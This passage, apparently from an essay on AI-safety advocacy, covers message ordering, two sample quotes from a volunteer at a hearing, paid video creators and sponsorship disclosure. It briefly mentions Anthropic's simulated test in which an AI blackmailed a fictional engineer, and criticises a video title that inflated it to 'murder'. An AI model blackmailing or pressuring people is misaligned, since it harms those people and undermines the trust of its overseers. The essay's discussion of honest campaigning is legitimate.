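This is awkward for campaigners who rely on authority. Soares, for example, suggests asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. That question may not persuade a conservative who distrusts those companies.

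However, Engagious also added an admission to the August script that the danger sounds like science fiction, and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm doesn't report group sizes or name a sponsor. More importantly, both scripts started with familiar harms, so the groups can't show that this order works better than starting with extinction. They do show that a speaker can start with jobs and still get to extinction within one message. Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

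Citing an incident only helps if the speaker describes it correctly. The Center for AI Safety lists "AIs blackmailing humans" among its real incidents, but the best-known case is a test Anthropic ran with a fictional engineer. If a volunteer presented that case as a real incident on local television, a guest who had read the system card could rebut them. The Hugging Face break-in is safer to cite because it happened to a real company.

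### The same quote, two ways

Suppose a state legislature is holding a hearing on a bill to make AI companies submit to independent safety tests. A local reporter stops a volunteer outside and asks why she came. She has a 14-year-old daughter, and what she fears most is extinction. If she starts with a familiar harm, she might say:

> "My daughter's 14, and she talks to a chatbot most nights. Nobody outside the company has checked what it tells a kid who's in trouble. We test car seats before anyone can sell them. This bill would make AI companies let independent people test their products first, and I think that's the least they can do."

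If she states her main fear, she might say:

> "I think AI could kill everyone, including my daughter. Companies are trying to build machines that beat people at nearly everything, and nobody knows how to control one. This bill would make them let independent people test their systems first. I'm for it, but it isn't enough. I want them to stop until somebody can show it's safe."

A listener who hears the quote about the chatbot learns what the bill does and can picture the problem it addresses. They learn nothing about superintelligence, and may reasonably but wrongly think the volunteer will be satisfied once chatbots are safe for teenagers. If the reporter later finds her posts about extinction, the listener may feel misled.

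In the quote about extinction, she says what she really believes, gives a reason, and makes clear that she wants more than the bill offers. She doesn't explain why a machine nobody can control would harm anyone, say how likely she thinks this is, or mention that many experts disagree. Listeners new to the idea may not take in anything after the first sentence. She also leaves out the problem of chatbots and children, which the bill might actually improve.

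She could keep the part about the chatbot and replace the part about car seats with "What scares me most is that they're trying to build AI nobody can control." That would be honest and still short, though the reporter might use only half of it.

### Paying video creators

A campaign group that doesn't want reporters to choose its words can pay other people to deliver its message. Since 2025, several AI safety groups have turned to people who already have large audiences on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* it sponsored got 1.8 million.

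The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators on condition that 60% of their posts in that time were about AI's effects on society. They didn't all have to talk about extinction. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mainly discusses AI and work. Paying creators lets campaigners try several messages on people who may never watch the local news, though it doesn't settle which message to use.

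View counts measure how many people a video reached, not whether it changed their minds or whether they understood it. Exaggeration also raises them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The experiment was a simulation, and nobody died. Campaigners who complain about newspaper headlines would be inconsistent if they excused that title because an ally wrote it.

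Payment also raises the question of disclosure. Viewers may trust a science presenter much as they trust a journalist, but a newspaper reporter normally can't take money from a group to cover its cause. Labelling a sponsored episode partly addresses this. A fellow's ordinary posts are harder to label, because the programme sets a quota of subjects rather than buying particular videos. Hidden funding would also help opponents such as David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who already complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

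Even a clear sponsorship label can leave out whether the presenter shares the sponsor's view, which viewers would want to know. Hank Green, *SciShow*'s best-known presenter, said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the various views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A presenter in his position could say at the start, if all of it were true: "ControlAI paid for this episode. It campaigns about the risk of human extinction, and I'm less worried about that than they are. They didn't get to approve the script."
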